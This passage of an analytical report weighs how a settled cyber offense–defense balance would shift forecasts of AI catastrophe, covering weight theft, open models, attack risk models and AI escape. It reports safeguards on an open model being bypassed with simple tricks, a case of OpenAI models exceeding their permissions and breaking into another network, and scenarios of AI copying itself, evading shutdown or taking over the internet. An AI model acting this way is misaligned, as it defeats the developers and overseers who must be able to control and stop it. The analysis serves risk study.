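The study asked participants what their estimate would be if an event happened, but didn't tell them to separate the event's effects from what it would reveal. Rosenberg and colleagues believe most people considered both. If someone gave the same estimate whether or not the event happened, two changes could therefore have cancelled out. For example, a run of AI-driven attacks might raise the estimate by showing that AI is more capable than expected, but also lower it by pushing governments to regulate AI.

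On the question about self-copying and shutdown, one concerned participant added ten points to their estimate because the finding would mean that dangerous AI was coming sooner. Another would be a little less worried, because testers would have caught the ability by 2030. A third thought the finding would bring danger sooner but also make a good policy response more likely, and was unsure of the net effect.

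The same distinction applies to a settled answer on cyber offense and defense. A forecaster who learns that attackers will win may change their estimate because of the consequences of model weights and power grids being easy targets. They may also conclude that AI has become extremely capable in general, including in biology and military planning. Only the change that comes from the consequences is about hacking itself. If someone then made every computer secure, that change would reverse, but the forecaster would still have a higher estimate of AI's general capabilities.

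### Why pessimists have more room to move

A forecaster's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. This limits how much any answer can raise an optimist's estimate. Someone whose estimate is 0.12% and who gives the offense-favoring outcome an even chance can rise to at most 0.24% on learning that it is true, because half of any higher number would exceed 0.12%. They could rise to 1.2% only if they had thought the outcome at most 10% likely. A pessimist at 20% who also gives it an even chance could end up anywhere from zero to 40%.

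If both camps are unsure whether cyber attackers or defenders will win, nearly all of any agreement has to come from pessimists becoming less worried. Proof that attackers will win could raise an optimist's estimate close to 20% only if the optimist had thought that outcome extremely unlikely.

The arithmetic works only if people's forecasts are consistent, and they often aren't. One skeptic said on a call that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward. The skeptic then realized that this meant the forecast was already too low, and decided to raise it tenfold. Concerned participants also misjudged what would change their estimates. They often expected particular AI policies to make little difference, yet several became less worried during the study because governments had started to pay attention.

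### Disagreements that go beyond 2030

Most of the disagreement did not depend on anything the participants expected to learn by 2030. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among skeptics and 88% among concerned participants), but they disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450.

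The two groups' forecasts are much closer over a thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%, for at least one of a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. But the concerned group put 35% on such an outcome before 2100, compared with the skeptics' 7.6%. So some of the dispute about AI catastrophe is about when it might happen. Evidence that attackers will have the advantage for the next decade matters much more to someone who expects AI to take charge in 2045 than to someone who expects that four centuries later.

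The groups also differed over how extinction might come about. The median probability of an AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 12% among the concerned and about 0.02% among the skeptics. The medians were 3% and 0.01% for extinction as an accident or side effect of AI, and 0.5% and 0.03% for people deliberately using AI to cause extinction. Medians of separate questions don't add up exactly, but human misuse is plainly a small part of the concerned group's estimate. News about human hackers could affect most of that estimate only if it were also evidence about AI acting on its own.

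Hacking came up in the participants' arguments about AI acting alone. Some skeptics held that an AI would need capable robots to gain power over the physical world. One concerned participant replied that it could do much through computer systems and bribe or blackmail people to do the rest. Another, making the best case for the skeptics, said that even a superintelligent AI might fail to break into military computers if many AIs of nearly equal ability had reasons to stop it. These disagreements are about the balance of cyber offense and defense between AIs in a distant future, and none of the 37 questions covered it.

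More fundamentally, the groups trusted different kinds of reasoning. Concerned participants stressed how many things would have to go right for humanity to survive, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. Skeptics thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future and preferred to start from how often similar things had happened before. They also stressed how many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out.

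One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break with all precedent needs theory to explain why this time is different. The reader's examples of things that have never existed included technology so interconnected that one strong hacker could take over all of it. Another reader answered that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

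If skeptics mistrust theory, demonstrations should persuade them more, and their answers support this. A finding that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown would raise their median estimate from 0.1% to 1%. AI models breaking into the Zero Energy test network is also a demonstration, but it shows skill at a task that people had set.

### What has happened since 2023

Most of the study's questions, including the one about cyberattacks, are due to resolve in 2030. The answers will also show how well participants judged in 2023 what would change their minds, because the actual changes in their estimates can be compared with the changes they predicted.

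By mid-2025, 38 near-term questions from the 2022 tournament had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and subject experts had performed about equally well on them, so this record doesn't show which camp to trust. It also found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. If the participants of 2023 made the same mistake, their probabilities for AI events may be too low, and so may the VOI of those events.

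### Newer forecasts from a larger panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports more recent estimates from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The panel answered between May 19 and June 10, 2026. For many questions, panelists considered both a slow future in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

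| Median expert forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

A catastrophe here means that AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. Humanity could recover from that, so these figures can't be compared with the 20% and 0.12% in the 2023 study.

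If AI progress is rapid, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe this century rises fivefold, but their forecast of cybercrime losses in 2031 rises by only about half. Losses grew from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the experts expect them to more than double again by 2031 even if progress is slow. Many expect much of the increase to come from deception, such as deepfakes and personalized scam messages, which does not require breaking through technical defenses. The smaller rise in losses therefore does not show that the experts consider hacking unimportant.

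The comparison of slow and rapid progress also doesn't isolate the effect of hacking on the forecasts. In the rapid scenario, AI gets better at hacking, biology, persuasion and running factories all at once, and the panel was not asked which of these makes catastrophe more likely. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity.

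The panel does expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters said 70%, and the public 35%. Both expert groups thought that such an event, if it happened, had an even chance of coming by 2035. They most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as the sources. An event that people already expect can't raise their estimate of catastrophe much when it happens. Someone who thinks it 62% likely can raise their estimate by a factor of at most 1.6, by the same arithmetic that limits the optimist. Reaching 2050 without such an event could lower the estimate by a much larger factor.

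The panel also saw an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such restrictions could change the cyber balance by affecting who gets the most capable models first. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting an initial release because the models had already been released.

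If a rival government copied the weights of a restricted model, the theft might never appear in the FBI's loss figures, and it wouldn't injure anyone on the day it happened. Neither the cybercrime forecast nor the cyberattack question from 2023 would cover it.

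## Stolen and openly released model weights

Once someone else has a copy of a model's weights, the developer can't refuse requests to that copy, monitor it for misuse or switch it off. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimated that the computing power to run a leading model cost less than half a cent per 750 words or so. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

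A powerful model can spread in four ways:

- Hackers break into the developer's network and copy the weights.
- An employee or contractor takes the weights or helps someone else take them.
- A rival trains another model to imitate the original's answers.
- A developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

Only break-ins depend directly on the balance between cyber offense and defense. (A model might also copy its own weights out, which is a problem of control more than of theft.)

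### Break-ins and insiders

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting software flaws or guessing passwords. Others include bribing or blackmailing an employee, getting an agent hired, tampering with a supplier's equipment, and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, so a spy agency that can't hack its way in may recruit an employee instead. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

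Good computer security still makes an insider's job harder, because model weights are very large files. Suppose a model has three trillion weights, each stored in one byte. If the hardware lets only one megabyte leave the system per second, copying the model takes 35 days, which gives the security team time to notice. RAND recommends such limits for the best-protected systems, but its experts argued heatedly about them. Some thought the limits would work without disrupting legitimate use, while others thought they would disrupt it and still not work.

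Such limits don't stop people from leaking ideas. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of the methods behind a better model. A rival who learns them still has to pay for the training, but may catch up sooner.

### How secure the laboratories are

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels according to the attackers a system can probably stop.

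| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | – |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run over 100 a year | 4 |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | 8 |

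RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A laboratory at that level would have to keep its weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except when using them to serve customers. The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

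RAND defined each level by the attackers it must stop, so the measures needed to reach a level can change as attackers' abilities change. In 2024 a criminal gang had only its members' skills, but an AI model can now break into a hardened test network for $168, so a laboratory may need better defenses than it did then just to stay at SL3.

The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says AI companies' security levels aren't public and offers an estimate instead. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places the leading companies at roughly SL3, which is not enough to stop governments. It also describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day of the model's limited release. The incident shows how access given to an outside company can defeat a restriction, although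 using a model is not the same as taking its weights.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) announced new measures, partly to prevent theft of its model weights. "Level 3" here refers to Anthropic's own scale, which is different from RAND's SL3. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company's 2026 policy requires protection against insiders and mentions SL4. The policy also recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including chief executives. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists preventing theft as a goal, but this doesn't mean the company can already keep out a leading state.

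### What a win for defenders would change

If the balance favors defense, a laboratory could afford to keep out even a leading state's hackers, which would be a large change from SL3. A government that wanted the weights would have to recruit or intimidate an insider, get into the building, or wait for a comparable model to become available. All of these are slower than hacking, and recruiting a spy carries a risk of exposure that hacking from abroad does not.

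An example with invented numbers shows how much risk might remain if hacking stopped working. Suppose a state has a 50% chance of stealing a laboratory's weights by hacking within a year, and an independent 30% chance of getting them through an insider. The chance that at least one method succeeds is 1 − (0.5 × 0.7), or 65%. If hacking stops working, the chance falls to 30%. But if three laboratories have equally good models, the state needs the weights from only one. If each laboratory has an independent 30% chance of losing its weights to an insider, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

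A laboratory's own government is harder to defend against. RAND assumed that the thief was a foreign state working in secret, and warned that weights are much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services use state power against domestic organizations. Better network security would not help much against a government that can send officers to the data center.

### Copying a model through its answers

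In distillation, a developer asks someone else's model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The developer can do this through ordinary customer accounts, so it can copy a laboratory's model even if the laboratory's network is unbreakable. The laboratory can limit how many questions each account asks and ban suspicious-looking accounts, but it can't refuse all customers without losing its business.

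People disagree about how well distilled copies perform. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) quotes an April 2026 White House memorandum stating that unauthorized distillation does not reproduce the original model's full performance. Lebovic replies that this had recently stopped being consistently true, citing the hacking ability of the Chinese model GLM-5.1.

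A later test fits the White House's view better. British and American government testers had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American models best at hacking reached 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap.

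Distillation also can't begin until outsiders have access to the original model. While a laboratory keeps its newest model to itself, a rival who wants that model has to steal the weights. Network security therefore matters most in the months before release, when the laboratory may have a model that nobody else can match.

### When developers publish the weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, organizations can run the model without sending private data to the developer, adapt it to their own work and study how it behaves. But the developer can't take the weights back. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

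Some developers of open models have tried to limit hackers' use of them. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after the release, Anthropic's researchers used simple tricks to get past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its finding is consistent with AISI's view that safeguards on open models are easy to remove.

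Moonshot tried to make its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, worse at hacking in the first place by removing material about cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
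| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, probably because exploiting software takes many of the same skills as writing it. An attacker who wants a stronger model can use DeepSeek's, or try to train the missing knowledge back into Kimi. One company's restraint therefore can't do much while others publish equally capable models.

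### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the gap by finding the first closed model that performed as well as a given open model. AISI tested the open model GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated networks, including the one used for the 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. CAISI ran its own tests of the same model. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compares models on a hacking index from the research group Epoch AI, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares their general ability.

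| Source | Ability | Open model | Months or days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
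| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo, the best American open model | 177 days |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap on its tests has narrowed. AISI warned that open models might not repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. By late September, Fasano and colleagues had concluded that an open model had repeated it, because GLM-5.3 could also build complete, working exploits by itself.

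Lower prices also make open models more attractive to attackers. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed Claude models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

A laboratory's real lead is probably longer than these figures. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available, and the company may have had an equally good model privately before then. The gap also grows between open releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3.

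Even so, the lead lasts only months. If open models are six months behind, a thief who copies a model's weights two months after its release gets its abilities four months earlier than someone who waits for an open model to match it. Secure storage can at most prevent that gain. It can't permanently keep the ability out of other hands if other developers keep publishing models that catch up.

### Whether theft decides who holds dangerous AI

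Nevo, who was first author on RAND's 2024 study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that theft matters enough to justify a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo's reasons are that AI is becoming part of America's economy, defense and infrastructure while it faces threats from skilled state hackers, and that weaker attackers will become more dangerous as they get help from AI. The argument is most persuasive for a model far ahead of all others. If a laboratory had an AI that could do most AI research or plan a war better than any general staff, one successful theft could give a hostile government the same advantage immediately.

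The security writer Joshua Saxe thinks efforts to keep strong AI from attackers will fail. His *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* gives the loss of monitoring as the reason. Attackers who used closed models had to create fake accounts and get around refusals, and the companies kept records that could later expose the attackers' methods and targets. With GLM-5.2, attackers can train away the refusals and run the model privately on eight advanced AI chips.

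Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, concludes that the best models should be available to as many defenders as possible, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their own software before releasing it. Saxe thinks attackers gain less because a skilled, well-funded team can already get into any organization it wants. Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open models, because otherwise much of the world's infrastructure would run on models under Chinese influence. As of July 2026, Saxe saw attackers using AI mostly to improve familiar methods and had not seen the crisis that supporters of restrictions expected.

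But even a few months can be valuable. While only selected organizations had Mythos Preview, they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Saxe claims that skilled teams can get into any organization. That presumably includes AI laboratories, which suggests that a government could steal a new model long before an open one caught up.

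Saxe and Nevo are mostly writing about different models. Saxe means models that anyone can already download and that are good enough to help today's criminals and spies. Nevo is most concerned about the newest models, which only their developers have so far. Someone could accept Saxe's account of how AI spreads and still think it matters a great deal who has the most powerful model for its first six months.

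### Which estimates would move

Suppose a laboratory finishes a model in January that no rival can match, begins selling access in March, and sees an open model catch up in September. The laboratory is the only one with a model this good for eight months if nobody steals the weights, but for only one month if a foreign government copies them in February. Either way, everyone else can download an equally good model in September, or sooner if the government publishes the stolen weights.

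Learning whether cyber attackers or defenders will win should therefore strongly affect estimates that depend on a short exclusive lead. News that defenders will win would relieve people who hope the leading laboratory will use those eight months to make its AI safe, as well as people who fear that a hostile government will attack with a stolen model. The same news might worry someone who mainly fears that a single company or government will become too powerful, because theft would have given it a competitor.

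How much an eight-month lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. If AI soon speeds up AI research, a laboratory could turn that lead into an advantage nobody can overcome, so it matters a great deal whether hackers can take the lead away. If progress stays gradual, rivals will still be close behind after eight months. People who agree about the security of laboratories can therefore disagree about how much a theft would matter.

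Estimates that depend on powerful AI eventually reaching many people should change much less. In Herd's scenario, someone eventually orders an AI to take over. Perfect network security would delay this only by the time open models take to catch up with closed ones. The same applies to the worry that terrorists will use an open model to help make a biological weapon. These estimates depend more on whether companies and governments keep allowing the most capable models to be published, and stronger cyber defense would not settle that.

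## People using AI for catastrophic cyberattacks

To kill much of humanity by hacking, terrorists with a stolen or downloaded copy of a powerful AI model would still have to break into a great many important systems, do damage that the operators couldn't quickly repair, and keep people without essentials until they died. Strong cyber defense would prevent the break-ins. If it failed, the attackers' success at the other two steps would depend mostly on equipment, supplies and repair crews.

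### From a break-in to mass death

| Link in the chain | How the cyber balance affects it | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| More attackers | Cheap hacking lets in people without the skill | What they want, and whether they fear arrest or retaliation |
| More attempts | AI does the slow technical work | How many victims a group can handle at once |
| More successes | This is what the balance measures | Whether organizations use the defenses available to them |
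| More damage per success | Weak defenses let an intruder spread further | Manual controls, spare equipment, other suppliers |
| Failed recovery | The intruder may be able to break in again | Backups, replacement parts, trained staff |
| Mass death | Hardly at all | Stocks of food, water and fuel, and help from outside |

Attackers' motives limit the danger. Ransomware gangs, which lock a company's files and demand payment, need victims who can still pay and a working financial system. Governments usually want to avoid retaliation. Easier hacking would increase the danger from groups that want to kill everyone, but it wouldn't create many such groups.

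### Nine models of AI-assisted attacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, put numbers on the first four links. They modeled nine kinds of attack, from an amateur who redirects a company's invoice payment to a government's best hackers stealing missile designs. Most of the others are forms of theft and extortion, and two are attacks by governments on electricity utilities. For each one, they calculated:

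expected yearly loss = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success

To estimate the chance of success, they split an attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what hackers do. They assumed that an attacker has to succeed at every step, so the probabilities multiply. These are their figures for a ransomware attack on a company with 75 to 250 employees, before any meaningful help from AI:

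| Step | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Get in through a flaw in a public-facing system | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Map the network | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Gather valuable files | 90% |
| Stay in contact with the malicious code | 90% |
| Copy the files out | 85% |
| Encrypt the victim's data | 80% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% |

Murray and colleagues estimated that about ten skilled gangs specialize in this kind of attack, and that each makes about 200 attempts a year. A successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Most of that is the cost of recovery, because only about 30% of victims pay the ransom. If 6.4% of attempts succeed, the expected loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million, or about $102 million a year.

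To add AI to the risk models, the researchers used two sets of test problems: Cybench, which contains puzzles from hacking contests, and BountyBench, which contains real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report them. They asked experts to suppose that attackers had an AI able to solve a particular problem and all the easier ones, and to estimate quantities such as how many gangs there would be and how often they would attack. Nine human experts did this for the model of ransomware attacks on small companies. For all nine risk models, the researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts. A computer simulation then combined the answers and their uncertainty.

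With the invented experts' answers, the most likely yearly loss was $103 million if the gangs had the best AI of 2025, and $196 million if they had an AI that could solve the hardest problems chosen from the two collections. The 90% ranges are very wide, from $9 million to $1.7 billion in the first case and from $30 million to $2.9 billion in the second. The $102 million is a simple product, while these figures come from the simulation, so the difference between $102 million and $103 million does not measure AI's effect. The human experts expected AI to increase losses much more than the invented experts did.

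The human experts also disagreed about what holds gangs back. Some pointed out that AI could do the most time-consuming work, such as finding flaws and writing exploits. Others thought the main obstacles weren't technical. The ransomware group LockBit, for example, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin from new partners. More attacks might also attract police attention, and there is a limit to the ransom a small company can pay.

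The formula shows how much an estimate of losses could change if the balance between cyber offense and defense were settled. If defenders cut attackers' chance of getting in from 60% to 6% and nothing else changed, the $102 million estimate would fall to about $10 million. If attackers succeeded every time, it would rise to $1.6 billion. Any further increase would have to come from more gangs, more attempts or costlier damage.

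The models are much less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe. In the larger of the two electricity scenarios, government hackers cut power to about a million customers by sending commands to about 30 substations at once. Murray and colleagues assume that these hackers want to do billions of dollars of damage without provoking clear retaliation. None of the nine models covers a group that wants to kill as many people as possible and so would not hold back like this. The researchers, who call their results illustrative, also measured all harm in dollars, did not model how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, and did not estimate rare extreme events separately.

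### Organizations that patch slowly

Even if AI gives defenders the advantage, they have to use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) contrasts "leading-edge" organizations such as Google, which invest heavily in security, with "trailing-edge" ones that run old software, have too few security staff and install updates late. It cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

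Neglecting security has often been a reasonable gamble because most steps of an attack used to need a skilled person, and there were far fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable companies. Suppose an attack costs a hacker $10,000 in time and has a 5% chance of earning $100,000. The hacker expects to earn $5,000, so he leaves the company alone. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the same attack makes an average profit of $4,000, even though the company's defenses are no worse.

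Murphy and Stone also expect AI to help attackers develop exploits sooner, so a slow company that learns to install updates as quickly as today's best defenders might still install them too late. They think many of these companies will spend more on security, but probably only after attacks cause them substantial damage.

News that defenders can win would therefore not show that all of them will. Organizations that use the best AI to find flaws can't make a small water utility install the fixes. The US government has also had trouble getting utilities to act. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic cybersecurity at water utilities but withdrew the policy after legal challenges from states and industry groups.

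### Efficient attacks and effective ones

AI could increase the number of cyberattacks without making them more powerful. In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI lets hackers do more in less time but doesn't make them much more effective. An effective operation gets into the intended system, makes it do what the attacker wants and avoids detection. Maschmeyer thinks this depends on deception, which current AI is bad at, and that AI is good at the detection defenders rely on. Large organizations also have more data for a defensive AI to work with, so on this view AI helps attackers least against the most important targets.

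Maschmeyer supports the argument with three cases:

- In 2025 an AI called Xbow reached the top of a leaderboard for people who report software flaws. It had submitted nearly 1,000, but a security researcher found that many were fairly basic.
- A Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to automate 80–90% of an operation against about 30 targets, and got into only a few. A group that needed one particular target would probably have failed.
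- Activists used AI to steal 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. A month earlier, another group had stolen more than 15 times as much without it.

These cases predate the strongest current models. GPT-6.2 Astra's success against the hardened Zero Energy network is hard to reconcile with Maschmeyer's view that AI becomes less useful as attacks get more complex. But no security team was watching that network, so the test shows little about whether AI can deceive alert defenders.

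Maschmeyer agrees with Murphy and Stone that organizations with weak security will suffer most, and warns that attackers may still win if patching stays slow. Murray and colleagues did not find that AI consistently helps weak attackers more than strong ones. Since most of their estimates came from the invented experts, this is only slight evidence against Maschmeyer.

Efficiency could still be dangerous if an attacker can cause a disaster through many easy break-ins. For example, shutting down thousands of small utilities that use the same equipment with its default passwords takes less cunning than getting into one well-guarded military command center. It mostly takes time and labor, and AI can supply both.

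### A forecast about critical infrastructure

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) concerned a much smaller event than a catastrophe. To count, an attack had to disrupt critical infrastructure in one of 19 large countries before July 1, 2026. A two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could be enough disruption. AI also had to play a substantial part, and a credible source, such as a government or major security company, had to link the attackers to a state.

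The question resolved no. The 67 forecasters' final combined estimate was 4%, but it dates from just before the deadline, so it shows little about how accurate their forecasts were in December.

The American cybersecurity agency CISA knew of about 100 internet-exposed water systems that hackers had targeted in July (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA: Over 100 Internet-Exposed Water Systems Targeted in July Cyberattacks*). In some towns the hackers affected the water pressure, and officials advised residents to boil their water as a precaution. Around the time those attacks began, Iran-backed hackers reportedly broke into a British power plant, which then shut down for four days.

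A four-day shutdown would easily have counted as a disruption, but AI's role in these attacks is unclear. The Chinese trade report *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (CBINEWS, 2026) said on August 17 that there was no evidence of AI use in the water attacks. Most of the victims were small community systems whose controllers were exposed to the internet with default or weak passwords. Two days later, American agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, which run pumps and other machinery. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that the agencies described this activity as reconnaissance and capability development.

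The answer for the same attacks might therefore have been yes or no, depending on what investigators learned about a script. The experts Sabin interviewed said that AI mainly reduces the time and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses. Better passwords would have protected many of the water systems whether or not the attackers used AI.

### Recovery, mass death and extinction

The British plant's shutdown did not affect the country's wider electricity supply, presumably because other plants could make up the difference. Large organizations also recovered from several failures in November 2026, when Microsoft had a daylong outage and a fault stopped flights across the United States for hours. In *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like*, Skinner (2026) notes that officials found no evidence that the failures were coordinated or malicious. Recovery would be harder if an attacker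 were deleting backups, damaging equipment and breaking in again.

A worldwide attack could also cut off the outside help that makes local failures survivable. A town without water can bring it in by tanker from neighboring towns, but not if they have lost their pumps too. If the power stayed off, water treatment, communications and transport would begin to fail, hospitals would run out of generator fuel, and shops would run out of food. If this lasted long enough in enough countries, very many people could die.

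Killing everyone with a cyberattack would be far harder than killing many people. Hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity, and survivors elsewhere could run some machinery by hand and start to rebuild. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable group attempts a worldwide attack by 2100, and that the attempt has a 50% chance of success if offense is favored and 5% if defense is. Suppose also that one in 20 successful attacks kills more than a tenth of humanity, and that humanity never recovers from one in 50 of those disasters. The chance of an attack that kills more than a tenth of humanity would then be 0.25% if offense is favored and 0.025% if defense is. The chance of one from which humanity never recovers would be 0.005% if offense is favored and 0.0005% if defense is.

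| Chance by 2100 | Offense favored | Defense favored |
|---|---|---|
| Successful worldwide attack | 5% | 0.5% |
| More than a tenth of humanity dies | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| Humanity never recovers | 0.005% | 0.0005% |

Every probability in the table is ten times higher if offense is favored than if defense is. The difference is 4.5 percentage points for a successful worldwide attack, but less than a hundredth of a point for an existential catastrophe. Even if offense is favored, the chance of an existential catastrophe would have to be 200 times higher to reach 1%.

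In Rosenberg and colleagues' 2023 study, the median concerned participant gave a 0.5% chance to extinction through deliberate misuse of AI. Even if hacking accounted for all of that risk, proof that defenders will win could lower an overall estimate of 20% by only about half a percentage point. The same proof could greatly reduce a forecast of financial losses, though scams and slow patching would remain.

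A cyberattack could contribute more to the risk of extinction by starting a war. The concerned participants said they would roughly double their estimates of the risk of catastrophe if major powers declared war on each other. Strong cyber defense would not necessarily remove this danger. Maschmeyer expects that as hacking gets harder, some attackers may gamble on a single dramatic strike, which could lead to an unintended conflict.

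Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026) reports that security experts are more worried about the governments and criminals already using AI than about such a swarm or an extinction-level event. Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, thinks the threat is less bad than people want to imagine but "worse than most people realise".

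Amodei and the security experts are partly talking about different attackers. Human hackers get tired, want to be paid and need a working society, and most of the reasons for expecting recovery depend on limits like these. A swarm of agents that controlled the internet might keep attacking while people tried to repair the damage. Barten suspects that an AI able to take over the internet could also take over the world, which is one reason to think the result could be permanent. A person might release such a swarm deliberately, but humanity's recovery would then depend on whether anyone could still stop the agents.

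## AI systems escaping their developers' control

People can stop an AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by itself, as long as they control the computers it runs on. They may lose that control if the AI escapes, but writers use "escape" for three different events:

- The AI acts outside its permissions, for example by using a company server in a way its developer never allowed.
- The AI gets out of its developer's systems, either by reaching outside computers over the internet or by copying its own weights to them.
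- The AI survives outside, with computing power and money that its developer can't cut off.

An AI can misuse access it already has without hacking anything. It usually has to exploit a flaw to escape a well-designed system, unless a person helps it. Once outside, it needs continued access to computers to keep running, and hacking is one way to get that access. In July 2026, OpenAI's models exceeded their permissions and broke into another company's network, but they never had to keep themselves running.

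### The intrusion into Hugging Face

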